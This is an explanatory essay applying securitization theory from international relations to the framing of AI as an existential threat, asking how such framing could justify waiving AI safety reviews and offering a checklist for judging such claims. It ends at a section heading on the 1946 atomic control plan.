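# Securitization theory and the framing of AI risk as an existential threat

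## What securitization means and why it matters for AI safety

In the study of international relations, securitization means turning a public issue into a question of security. Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, known as the Copenhagen School, developed securitization theory in the last years of the Cold War. They argued that calling something a threat to survival is itself a political act. If the right people accept the claim, a government can take steps that its normal rules would forbid or delay. According to Stephane Baele and Catarina Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, researchers have applied the idea mostly to migration, religion, the environment and health.

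Advanced AI is a newer candidate for securitization. People who fear that it could end or disempower humanity have often called it a threat to survival, many of them to win safety reviews. The same claim may later help officials justify skipping those reviews. If a nation's survival seems to depend on having the strongest system first, a test that delays the system by two months starts to look like a danger itself.

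A safety review is any test, assessment or approval that an AI model must pass before its developer trains it further, releases it or uses it. A waiver is a decision by someone in authority to let a model skip a required review or proceed without passing it. The main advocates of reviews are AI safety researchers, outside evaluation groups and some legislators. In *Locked Down* (2026), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes some of the forms of review proposed or established in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, provides for evaluators from outside both government and the AI companies. A 2026 executive order creates a nominally voluntary process in which the government sees the most capable models before anyone else and has about four weeks to reach a decision on them.

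### Security as a speech act

The political scientist Ole Wæver opened *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) by criticizing the security debates of the 1980s. Reformers in those debates wanted "security" to cover more than armies, including issues such as welfare, refugees and the environment. Wæver rejected two assumptions he thought they had taken over from the people they were criticizing: that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

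His alternative came from the philosophy of language. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A person who writes "I bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will makes the bequest by writing those words. Promises, bets and the naming of ships work the same way. Austin distinguished the words a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying them (such as warning or promising) and the effects on listeners, who may become afraid or start to rely on the promise.

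Wæver treated "security" as something a speaker does in speaking, and wrote that "the utterance itself is the act". On his account, a minister who says that migration endangers the nation's survival is, with those words, moving migration into a special category and claiming a right to use whatever means will stop it.

A speech act can also misfire. A passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship's bow has not named the ship, and a government that calls something a security issue may fail to win support. Wæver compared making such a claim to raising a bet, because a state that declares its survival at stake over one issue and then fails to get its way puts its authority in doubt on every other issue too. He remarked that small states are often careful not to call an inconvenience a security problem when they can do nothing about it, and gave Finland's dealings with the Soviet Union as an example.

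In this early version of the theory, the power to securitize belongs almost entirely to the state and its elites. Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be one. In his account, power holders can change the rules of the game while others are playing it, and they can always try to gain control of an issue by declaring it a security problem.

### The parts of the process, in one case

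Three years later, in *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a framework of separate parts that a researcher can look for in any given case. Baele and Thomson illustrate these parts with the Covid-19 pandemic, and France in March 2020 provides examples of most of them.

The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that makes the claim. In France this was President Emmanuel Macron, who proclaimed that the country was at war. Heads of state are the most obvious actors, but the 1998 framework also includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. This matters for AI because many of the warnings have come from researchers and company heads.

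Macron's speech was a *securitizing move*, which is a claim that something threatens survival and calls for exceptional action, whether or not anyone accepts the claim. In this theory, an *existential threat* is whatever the speaker presents as endangering survival (here, the virus).

The *referent object* is what the speaker says needs protection. Macron spoke of protecting fellow citizens and the cohesion of the nation. The object must have a recognized claim to survive, but it does not have to be a state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, takes a long list from the 1998 book that includes a form of government, an industry, a religious community, the planet's climate and a single local species.

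*Extraordinary measures* are actions that break or bypass the rules that normally apply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, France confined its population to their homes in peacetime, and Donald Trump used an executive order of 2 April 2020 to have two cabinet secretaries coordinate the production of medical supplies. Neither step would probably have gone through so quickly in an ordinary year.

The *audience* is the people whose acceptance turns a securitizing move into a securitization. For Macron it was chiefly the French public. Most people stayed at home, which is some evidence that they accepted his claim, although the fines for going out would have kept some of them at home anyway. Wæver did not work out a role for the audience in his 1995 chapter. *'Securitization' revisited* (Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the rule from the 1998 book that an issue is securitized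 "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Scholars have argued ever since the book appeared about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has accepted.

Audiences did not automatically or fully accept the framing of COVID-19 as an emergency in 2020. Politicians in several countries demanded more parliamentary scrutiny or more proportionate measures. Sweden largely avoided the language of war, appealed to individual responsibility, and set softer rules.

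In remarks that Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada published, Buzan defines securitization more plainly as a big threat to something that a group of people value highly, leading to a call for extreme measures. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, under which a securitization succeeds when a political community comes to share the view that something is an existential threat, and that shared view makes a call for exceptional measures possible. Because this definition requires only that the call become possible, a securitization can succeed before any official has broken a rule. Anyone looking for its effects on safety review therefore has to establish both that an audience accepted the claim and that somebody then used that acceptance to set a review aside.

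### From non-political to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also placed public issues on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. Governments leave non-political matters alone, and the public does not argue about them. A coronavirus that circulates only among bats is one example. Political matters include hospital budgets and vaccine purchases. Governments make decisions about them, spend money on them and answer to critics under the usual procedures. A matter becomes securitized when someone gets it exempted from those procedures by presenting it as an urgent question of survival.

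Issues can move from normal politics into emergency handling and back again, and the move back is called *desecuritization*. Governments desecuritized Covid-19 when they went back to managing it through ordinary health services and budgets.

The contrast between normal rules and the exception draws on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. But *Concepts of politics in securitization studies* (Gad and Petersen, 2011) describes reducing the theory to one sovereign imposing its will as a caricature, and Wæver prefers Hannah Arendt's view of politics as something people do together.

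A law that requires AI developers to submit their models for testing falls in the middle of the scale. A legislature debates it, an agency applies it, and a company that dislikes the result can go to court. Because such a law is not an extraordinary measure, a person who asks for it only half fits the definition of a securitizing actor, even if they use very alarming words. Someone who wants the president to halt all training by decree tomorrow fits it much better. But once advocates have persuaded an audience that survival is at stake, another speaker can use that belief to argue for a different remedy. If that remedy is an extraordinary measure, it can set aside the rules that bind in normal times, including mandatory safety reviews.

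### Why Wæver wanted less security

People naturally want to use such an effective label for a good cause. Buzan observed that the word "security" signals danger and sets priorities, and he expected it to persist in environmental debates for that reason alone. By the end of the 1980s, campaigners were speaking of "environmental security", the Brundtland Commission had used the phrase in *Our Common Future*, and a US secretary of state was describing environmental problems as threats to the security of citizens. Wæver argued that it did not make sense to frame environmental problems this way.

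Part of Wæver's argument is that defining security too broadly empties the concept. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg had proposed to base security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Anything that can hurt a person then becomes a security problem, and the word ends up covering everything politically desirable. Wæver did not object to their goals, but he thought the proposal left the defence establishment untroubled while helping to spread the habit of treating social problems as matters of defence.

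Wæver was more willing to accept new kinds of threat than new things to protect. He did not limit security to military threats, because an economic or political attack that could end a state's independence raises the same question as an invasion. But in 1995 he held that the concept of security refers to the state (with a limited extension to societies defending an identity), because only the state had a tradition and a set of practices that gave the word a definite meaning. Taken strictly, this leaves "the security of humanity" without much meaning. He and Buzan later made room for it with the concept of macrosecuritization, in which the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than any state.

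More important to the case, the label "security" carries a logic that Wæver traced to war, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. In war, each side's survival as an independent unit is at stake. Every other question has to wait, since a state that does not survive cannot answer them. Each side therefore has reason to use everything it has, the other responds in kind, and the outcome is victory or defeat. Wæver argued that people can repeat this sequence where there is no fighting, and that using the word "security" encourages them to do so.

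Pollution fits the sequence badly because security had always concerned contests between wills, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintended. Wæver offered this more to explain why the phrase sounded odd to specialists than as an objection. He took a second doubt from Richard Moss, who warned that a security framing hands the problem to the kind of powerful central state bodies that repel armies, which are poor at dealing with most environmental problems, especially global ones. Daniel Deudney worried about nationalism. People who think in terms of security divide the world into us and them and look for the danger abroad, so they tend to overlook what their own country contributes. Wæver's remaining doubt was that security is politically defensive, and those who invoke it protect the status quo whether or not it deserves protection.

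He also noticed that security officials had started to welcome the idea. Before 1989 they distrusted talk of non-military threats because it implied that armies were getting too much of the money. After 1989, with the old enemy gone, they took it up to stay relevant and keep their analysts in work, so the campaigners gained allies with different motives.

Buzan preferred to treat the environment as an ordinary economic matter, in which producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count the damage in their regular accounts. He thought this might do more good in the long run than giving the state emergency powers by analogy with war.

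These doubts apply to AI unevenly. Deudney's applies well, because a dangerous model can come out of a domestic laboratory while everyone is watching foreign ones. Moss's applies in part. Central security bodies may lack the technical skill to test a model, but a government that wants to secure a data centre against spies will need them. The point about wills fits least well, because some of the people who warn about AI fear systems that pursue their own goals against human resistance, which is much closer to a contest of wills than acid rain was. Listeners who find that idea far-fetched can easily substitute a rival government, which undoubtedly has a will.

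Wæver's preference for desecuritization, which he summed up as "less security, more politics!", grew out of the divided Europe of the Cold War. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated many things as threats to the survival of the system, including ordinary contact with the West. Anyone who pushed openly for change risked giving them a pretext to crush the effort. Under its policy of détente, Willy Brandt's West German government therefore reassured the Eastern regimes about the status quo in order to change it later. It reasoned that regimes with fewer threats to point to would have fewer excuses. Egbert Jahn, a colleague of Wæver's, described the task as turning threats into challenges, which a government can handle by ordinary means.

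In 1989 the Eastern regimes collapsed from the centre. Wæver read this as a failed speech act, in which the elites had lost confidence in their own account of things and nobody wanted to be the one to call the country to order. He thought détente had helped make the collapse possible, but did not claim that it had brought the regimes down. He admitted that he arrived at this reading after the fact. Early in 1989 he had written about the possibility of such failures but had not drawn the conclusion.

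The same experience explains why Wæver would not treat security as something to accumulate. He defines both insecurity and security as situations with a security problem, which differ in whether there is some response to it. People who are at ease about something do not describe it as secure, because the question of security does not come up. More protection can move a country from insecurity to security, but only ordinary politics can move it to a situation with no security problem.

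Wæver never made this an absolute rule. In a later paper cited by Baele and Thomson, he and Carsten Bagge Laustsen call desecuritization the ideal, other things being equal, arguing that securitization has anti-democratic effects and tends to stimulate conflict and escalation. At the end of the 1995 chapter, Wæver concedes that securitization may at times seem necessary. He had in mind post-Cold War Europe, where leaders might restrain a return to great-power rivalry by invoking the danger of the continent breaking apart. Other scholars have since gone further and argued that some emergencies, including climate change, warrant securitization.

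### Existential threat and existential risk

Philosophers and AI safety researchers use *existential risk* to mean a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a risk can exist without anyone noticing it. An undetected asteroid on course for Earth is an existential risk, but it is not an existential threat in the Copenhagen sense because no one has presented it as one.

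In securitization theory, a threat can be existential even if nobody would die, and such cases are common. Wæver discussed societies that fear for their identity under European integration, and described the run of Danish television programmes and seminars on "Danishness" that accompanied Denmark's acceptance of the European Union. A people that fears it will no longer be able to live as itself faces an existential threat in the theory's sense.

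An existential risk always concerns the survival of humanity as a whole, whereas an existential threat may concern the survival of only one country, industry or species. Suppose an official says that losing a race in AI would be an existential threat to the United States, and a researcher says that AI poses an existential risk of ten per cent. The official has a reason to speed up AI development and the researcher has a reason to slow it down, but a listener who confuses the two terms may think that they agree.

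A speaker can estimate a risk without demanding exceptional action, as insurers routinely do. The estimate becomes part of a securitizing move when the speaker adds that ordinary procedures are inadequate. Some scholars would put much of the talk about AI risk in a separate category, riskification, in which the speaker presents a danger as a lasting condition to manage by precaution.

### Constructed and unreal

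When Copenhagen scholars say that threats are constructed, they mean that people construct a thing's status as a threat, along with the permissions that go with that status. Readers new to the theory often take them to mean, more broadly, that the threats are imaginary. According to Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, the "security-ness" of a thing comes from the dealings between a securitizing actor and an audience and does not depend on objective features.

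Whether an issue is treated as a security threat can vary independently of how dangerous it is. Covid-19 was deadly in both Sweden and France, but the two governments framed it differently. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorist attacks do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. A threat can also be securitized even if it doesn't exist. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open with the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of weapons of mass destruction ready for use.

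Wæver invites some of the misunderstanding by writing that something is, by definition, a security problem when the elites declare it to be so, which sounds like a denial that facts matter. But in a note to the same chapter, he remarks that people often use the rhetoric of security where survival is not actually threatened, which makes sense only if survival is threatened in other cases. He also notes that environmental threats are mostly unintentional, but adds that this does not make them any less serious.

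A person can therefore believe both that AI is quite likely to cause a catastrophe and that announcing this is a political act with side effects. Securitization theory can't be used to show whether the danger is real or exaggerated; that requires evidence about AI systems.

### Two uses of the word "securitization"

Writers on AI policy often use the word more concretely, to mean the transfer of control over AI to national security agencies. Leicht uses it this way when he describes American officials limiting access to the strongest models and shifting control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the same transfer without using the word. He expected fear to spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, and the national security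 state to become heavily involved in some form.

The theory never caught on in American universities, which may partly explain the looser usage. Baele and Thomson count more than seventy articles on securitization in the European journal *Security Dialogue* since 1995, compared with three in the American journal *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*. A writer in Washington could easily pick up the word without the theory. One exception is *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which applies the Copenhagen sense to Aschenbrenner's work and argues that he constructs AI as a matter of national security in a way that is itself dangerous.

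Either kind of securitization can happen without the other. Congress could pass an ordinary statute giving an intelligence agency the job of testing AI models, with oversight from committees and courts. That would be securitization as Leicht uses the word, but it might involve no extraordinary measure. The lockdowns of 2020 were securitization in the Copenhagen sense, though intelligence agencies played little part in them.

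Still, the two often go together. Baele and Thomson summarize Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that presenting the disease as a security threat raised money and attention but also pushed the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Leicht fears something similar for AI. He agrees with the safety advocates who expect the security state to put deployment ahead of safety for short-sighted political reasons, though he also thinks the national security risks are real and some transfer of control is bound to happen. His practical concern is secrecy. Once the important information is classified and the procedures are hard to audit, the agencies can argue that only they are competent to judge a model, and outsiders would have no easy way to tell whether a model had passed a review or somebody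 had waived it.

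## When a security claim succeeds

Anyone can claim that something threatens the survival of a nation or of humanity, but scholars of securitization disagree about what else has to happen for the claim to succeed. If a government persuades everyone of a threat and takes drastic steps against it, the securitization has succeeded in these scholars' sense, even if the steps leave people worse protected than before.

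### What makes a claim easier to accept

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions", which Stritzel (2007) quotes and criticizes in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. One is that the speaker must follow the "grammar of security" by saying that survival is at stake and that action cannot wait. Another is the speaker's standing with the audience. The third is the nature of the threat, whose features can help or hinder the claim. For example, people who have lived through an invasion are easier to persuade that tanks at the border are a threat.

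Warnings that AI could end humanity meet these conditions unevenly. They easily fit the form of a security claim, but the speakers' standing is mixed because a researcher or company head can speak with authority about what a model does but cannot suspend a law. Audiences have no past AI catastrophe to remember, but they have long experience of thinking about hostile states. An official who warns about a rival country's AI can draw on that experience, so audiences may well find this warning easier to accept.

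The condition about the threat itself fits poorly with a theory in which speakers and audiences construct threats. Stritzel points out that it seems to let facts about the world partly determine whether a security claim succeeds. Wæver later explained that he meant things people have historically associated with danger, which makes the role of facts indirect.

### When did Britain securitize Iraq?

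*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) uses Tony Blair's campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show how hard it is to date a securitization. Saddam Hussein's weapons programme may have been securitized when Blair publicly described it as an imminent danger, when Parliament voted to send troops, or when the invasion began. Each date has some support in the Copenhagen School's writing.

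Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares the conflicting passages of the 1998 book. One passage lists emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitization. According to the page before, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, and arguing that there is an existential threat is enough. A few pages later, the book says that the audience decides. Floyd's best reconstruction is that an issue becomes securitized when an audience accepts the claim, but that the securitization "succeeds" only if extraordinary measures follow.

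Whether AI has been securitized depends on when a security claim counts as successful. If speech is enough, researchers and company heads securitized AI some time ago. If somebody also has to break a rule because of what they said, it is much less clear that AI has been securitized.

### Audiences, settings and slow build-up

In 2005 Thierry Balzacq argued that the original theory attributed too much power to words. According to Vuori's summary in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (2025), Balzacq treats securitization as a strategic practice in which a speaker tries to win over a particular audience. The result depends on the circumstances, what the audience already feels and believes, and the power each side has. The same claim may persuade a frightened parliament but not a committee of engineers.

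It therefore matters which audience counts. According to *'Securitization' revisited*, which Balzacq co-wrote, an audience can give a speaker moral support, a formal mandate, or both. The political scientist Paul Roe found that Blair won a mandate from Parliament but not the moral support of the British public. Balzacq and his co-authors suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. Some scholars have proposed a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim, but policies change by degrees.

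The enabling audience for a waiver of an AI safety review could be very small. An official with the power to grant the waiver needs cooperative lawyers and perhaps a superior's approval, but not the support of voters.

Stritzel's framework has three layers: the text of the claim, the existing discourse around it, and the positional power of the people involved. He illustrates it with organized crime in the United States. By the 1950s, films had given Americans a stock image of the gangster, with a Thompson gun and an Italian accent, and officials who wanted to present organized crime as a national menace could readily draw on it. The main securitizing actor for much of this period was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics. It worked largely in the background by controlling the flow of information, so a researcher who read only famous speeches would miss it. Decades of films about machines turning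 on their makers probably provide a similar stock image for warnings about AI, though they may also make those warnings easier to laugh off.

Stritzel also thinks the Copenhagen School overlooks security claims that people never make. A speaker who knows that an audience will not listen may never try, which leaves researchers no speech to study.

McDonald objects to the focus on a single moment. By August 2001, the politician Pauline Hanson had been campaigning against immigration in Australia since the mid-1990s, and the country had already set up detention centres for asylum seekers. That month the government used the military to blockade the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum seekers, and set aside parts of international refugee law. Ministers spoke of an immediate threat to security, and the public went along. The episode looks like a complete securitization in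 two months only if the earlier years are left out. Either those years prepared the audience for the ministers' claim, or most of the securitizing had happened before the ministers made it.

He also objects to the theory's focus on leaders. Photographs and television images can make people see a threat without a leader's help. And people with little power appear in the theory mostly as an audience, if at all, even when they are contesting what "security" should mean.

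### In defence of the speech act

Vuori thinks the critics have blurred Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in speaking and the effects on listeners. In speaking, a securitizing actor tries to change rights and duties, including who may now do what about the issue and who has to put up with it. An analyst can find that attempt in the words themselves, but studying fear, persuasion and changed votes takes evidence about the listeners.

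Context still matters on this view. The speaker needs a suitable position, and the people involved have to agree on what act the speaker has performed. A single speech is rarely enough, except in heavily codified cases such as a declaration of war. Vuori argues that speech also changes the context, even when it fails. Listeners who catch a leader lying about one threat may assume the next warning is also a lie.

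The best argument for this reading, which Vuori takes from Wæver, is about responsibility. If circumstances produce securitizations, no one in particular has acted, so there is no one to blame for the consequences. For Vuori, a securitization can also be complete even if the policy that follows is disastrous. Because no political speech convinces everybody, he cites a graded scale by Karyotis and colleagues that runs from overwhelming failure through precarious, conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success.

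Changes in rights and duties are much harder to find when a few hundred scientists sign a statement about extinction than when a parliament declares war, because the statement does not change anyone's legal powers.

### Who gets to decide that it worked?

Floyd objects that the Copenhagen School defines security as whatever actors make of it, but then overrides their judgment. If a government believes it is dealing with a security threat but responds through ordinary channels, a Copenhagen School scholar counts the securitization as unsuccessful. She proposes a test based on what practitioners do. Securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or someone under their instruction changes their behaviour, and they justify the change by pointing to the threat. The threat need not be existential and the response need not be extraordinary.

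Mark Salter had suggested treating new executive powers as the evidence that a securitization has succeeded, but Floyd replies that officials might have wanted those powers anyway. A stated justification at least ties the action to the threat. It does not prove that the speaker is sincere, and Floyd accepts that some securitizations mainly benefit the people who carry them out.

She also drops the requirement that an audience approve. She treats a securitizing move as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect someone, or both. If an aggressor believes the warning and backs down, nobody needs to act, and the securitization fails because its audience accepted it. The people the government promises to protect may reject the promise, and the government may act anyway.

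Floyd calls a warning about a threat a "securitizing request" when the speaker has no power to act on the threat or to order others to act. Most warnings from AI safety researchers would be requests by this definition. Company heads are a less clear case because they can at least order changes inside their companies.

Any policy with a security justification can pass Floyd's test. She answers that this is a problem only for scholars who think they understand security better than the people who practise it. But anyone worried about waivers mainly needs to know whether an official broke a rule. Her separate description of the exception in liberal democracies is more helpful. She says governments there seldom suspend the law outright, and instead pass new laws, grant emergency powers, or apply existing security powers to a new kind of problem. The US Commerce Department seems to have done the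 last of these when it used export controls to force the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026.

### Security without an announcement

Didier Bigo and other scholars of the Paris School study security through the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the people who run their databases. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay Bigo co-wrote, argues that these professionals often make something a security matter without using the language of emergency. They decide what data to collect and whom to check, and their routines reflect an idea of what the threat is.

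French waiting zones show how far a state can restrict rights without declaring an exception. Parliament created them by ordinary law. A foreigner held in one at an airport may be standing on French soil without having legally entered France. The zone even extends to a hospital or an administrative office if the person is taken there. People held in the zone have less access to a judge and narrower rights of appeal, and officials can hold them for longer than ordinary criminal procedure allows.

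According to Vuori, Wæver replies that a theory of practices ends up trying to map every interaction between people and loses sight of politics. That seems a fair warning about method, but the waiting zones are still real, and a government could weaken the testing of AI models just as quietly, by changing who does it and what they have to check.

### A danger people believe in, and no suspended rule

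Many Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

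Fewer people agree when a survey question requires a stronger commitment. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, and can hold either view without wanting emergency powers.

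People want fairly ordinary measures, which a legislature could adopt without breaking any rules. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

Some passages in the 1998 book require rule-breaking, which would rule this case out as securitization, but others require only that a threat be argued for and widely accepted, provided the belief is strong enough to make emergency measures possible. The 6 per cent figure makes it doubtful that the case meets even this looser standard.

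In Balzacq's terms, the public has offered a kind of moral support, but no enabling audience has turned it into a mandate. Stritzel would ask why the claim appeals to some people more than others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports such a difference. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent, although both groups lived through the same years of warnings.

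Vuori would find many securitizing moves in these years but very little change in anyone's rights or duties. Floyd would say nothing has been securitized until someone with power acts on the threat. Bigo would ignore the polls and ask whether security agencies have started to handle AI as part of their normal work, which they could do whatever the public believes.

McDonald's account is the most useful for thinking about what comes next. The detention centres of the 1990s made the *Tampa* blockade easier, though not inevitable. Public belief in an AI threat could likewise go unused for years and then help a politician who wants something quite different from independent standards. There are few studies of how often this happens because, as Ruzicka complains in *Failed securitization*, scholars have looked almost only at successful cases.

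### An emergency measure that nobody debated

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court warrants that a 1978 law normally required. A few congressional leaders and government lawyers knew about the programme, but the public learned of it only in December 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed it.

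Most Americans already accepted that terrorism threatened the country, but they had no chance to accept or reject this measure. If they were the audience, Bush broke the rules with only half the acceptance the Copenhagen School requires. If the audience was the small circle whose support Bush needed, the securitization was complete. Balzacq's idea of an enabling audience suggests it was the small circle, and I see no better way to keep audiences in the theory.

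Secrecy shows Stritzel's positional power in its purest form, since the people who controlled the information also controlled who could object. It also supports McDonald's criticism of the focus on leaders' speeches, because for four years there was no public speech about the programme to analyse. Vuori's version of the theory fits secrecy better than one might expect, because an order signed in a closed room can change rights and duties as surely as a televised address, as long as the people who receive it treat it as binding.

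Floyd can explain the case most easily. She expects some securitizations to stay hidden, and she notes that leaders can seldom carry out a security policy alone. They have to give orders, which tend to include reasons, though a researcher may have to wait years to read them. Bigo would care less about Bush's signature than about the analysts and databases that made the programme routine.

In an AI case, a president might sign a classified order letting a company deploy a model before completing the required tests, on the grounds that a rival state is close behind. The order could cite a fear that most voters share, but they would never hear about the tests.

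### A checklist for claims about AI

Polls are a poor guide to securitization that happens in secret, and a test based only on official action misses the slow growth of public belief. The questions below are therefore based on the Copenhagen School's concept of an audience, Balzacq's way of identifying that audience, and Floyd's requirement of a stated justification.

1. Does the speaker say that AI threatens the survival of something, and also that ordinary rules cannot deal with it? Without both parts, the claim is a forecast or a normal policy argument, and not yet a securitizing move.
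2. Who could grant what the speaker wants? For a statute it is a legislature. For a waiver it may be one official and a lawyer.
3. Has that audience accepted both the threat and the need to go outside the rules? Votes, orders and internal memos are good evidence. Polls help only where the public is the audience or can put pressure on it. If the answer is no, the claim is *only a move*. The 2026 polls fall short here, because respondents accepted the danger and asked for ordinary regulation.
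4. Has anyone with authority then broken or bypassed a rule that would otherwise have bound them? If not, it is *an accepted claim* and nothing more. A transfer of testing to a security agency by ordinary law also stops at this point, though the French waiting zones are a reason to read the details of such a law closely.
5. Did that person justify the step by the same threat, in public or in the order itself? If so, it is *an accepted claim followed by exceptional action*. If the person gave some other reason, or none, the step might have happened without the claim, and the link between them still needs evidence.

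## Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

An official who wants a waiver in Washington knows whom to persuade, but someone who wants protection for humanity has a harder time because no legislature or president answers to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver addressed this problem in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). In *macrosecuritization*, their term for securitization above the level of the state, the referent object can be a civilization, a way of ordering the world or, in the cases most relevant here, the human species.

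Buzan and Wæver had always expected security politics to be most active at a middle level, between the individual and the world, where states and similar groups face one another. Such groups easily present each other as threats, while people who speak for the individual or the whole planet struggle to find an audience. Their 1998 book with de Wilde gives a further reason. A quarrel with a neighbouring state strengthens people's loyalty and their sense of who "we" are, which makes the next warning about that neighbour easier to believe. Humanity as a whole has no such rival. Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* quotes Buzan and Wæver as writing that the global level has "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they add that circumstances could change this.

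They still found four candidates for macrosecuritization: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Vuori explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that a macrosecuritization gathers many smaller security claims under one heading and may rank them. In the 1960s, for example, a government fighting local rebels could present them as part of a worldwide communist threat. This worked well in Indonesia because anti-communism fitted an older way of talking about "bad elements" in society. The war on terror did not take hold there in the same way after the fall of Suharto.

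Each macrosecuritization also involves a universal claim. Marxists and others with inclusive ideologies offer everyone what they regard as the best life, while those with exclusive ideologies, such as Nazis, claim superior rights for one group. Other speakers defend an existing international order or warn of physical danger to everybody, as in warnings about human extinction from AI. A promise to win the AI race for the free world is closer to the inclusive kind, which in practice can look very much like the defence of one bloc against another.

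Vuori also notes a legal difference between national and planetary emergencies that matters for safety review. Most states have laws that give particular officials particular powers in a national emergency. Declaring a planetary climate emergency recognizes a danger but gives nobody new powers. An American politician who believes AI threatens all of humanity can therefore use only national emergency powers. To use them, the politician has to explain how AI threatens the United States, and listeners will want to know which foreign country is behind the threat.

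The largest referent object is not always the most persuasive. In Vuori's reading, the campaign that led to the UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons achieved more by talking about humanitarian harm than earlier campaigners had by talking about the end of civilization.

### Why great powers put the nation first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so often fail to act against dangers that could kill everyone, including their own citizens. He completed it at the University of Toronto a few months before his death in March 2023. The abstract, which appears in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three detailed case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence (from 2014).

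Sears also looked more briefly at other cases. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*, which relies heavily on the dissertation, lists ten in all, from the ozone hole to biodiversity loss. For Sears, a macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents something as a threat to humanity's survival and calls for extraordinary action to avert it, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralize the danger. By Futerman's account, four of the ten cases were at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The 1946 plan began promisingly but failed.

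The explanation starts from the lack of a world authority that could serve as the audience and act for humanity. Without one, the great powers decide together whether anything happens. In an earlier paper, Sears counted a state as a great power only if it could destroy humanity. Of the eight states he measured, only the United States, Russia and China qualified.

These governments hear two competing accounts of the danger. One is that the technology threatens everybody, so states should jointly restrain themselves. The other is that a rival who gets the technology first would threaten the nation, so the nation should get it first. Sears found that the great powers have room to agree when the first account prevails, but that fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger when the second does.

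He proposed that three factors decide which account prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a government that expects to be overtaken is less willing to restrain itself. The second is which domestic groups have the power and the motive to promote one account or the other. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat.

The theory is plausible, but Sears's definition of failure makes it look stronger than it is. The definition includes the bad outcome, so any failed macrosecuritization has by definition left people in danger. When Futerman wrote that national securitization was therefore "definitionally" dangerous, a reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman accepted that he had worded the point badly and called the definition slippery. The theory needs evidence that the national account causes the weak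 response.

National stakes could explain both the appeals to humanity and the restraint. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, so no great power had to give up much to save it. If governments talk about humanity mainly when restraint requires little sacrifice, we can learn little from that talk about why they acted. Sears used detailed case studies partly because they can distinguish between such explanations, but there are only three of them.

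Scholars also disagree about which cases succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since declaring an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time may run out. Whether limits on the spread of nuclear weapons count as a success depends on whether the danger was the weapons' spread or their existence. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but it left the existing arsenals in place.

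### The atomic control plan of 1946

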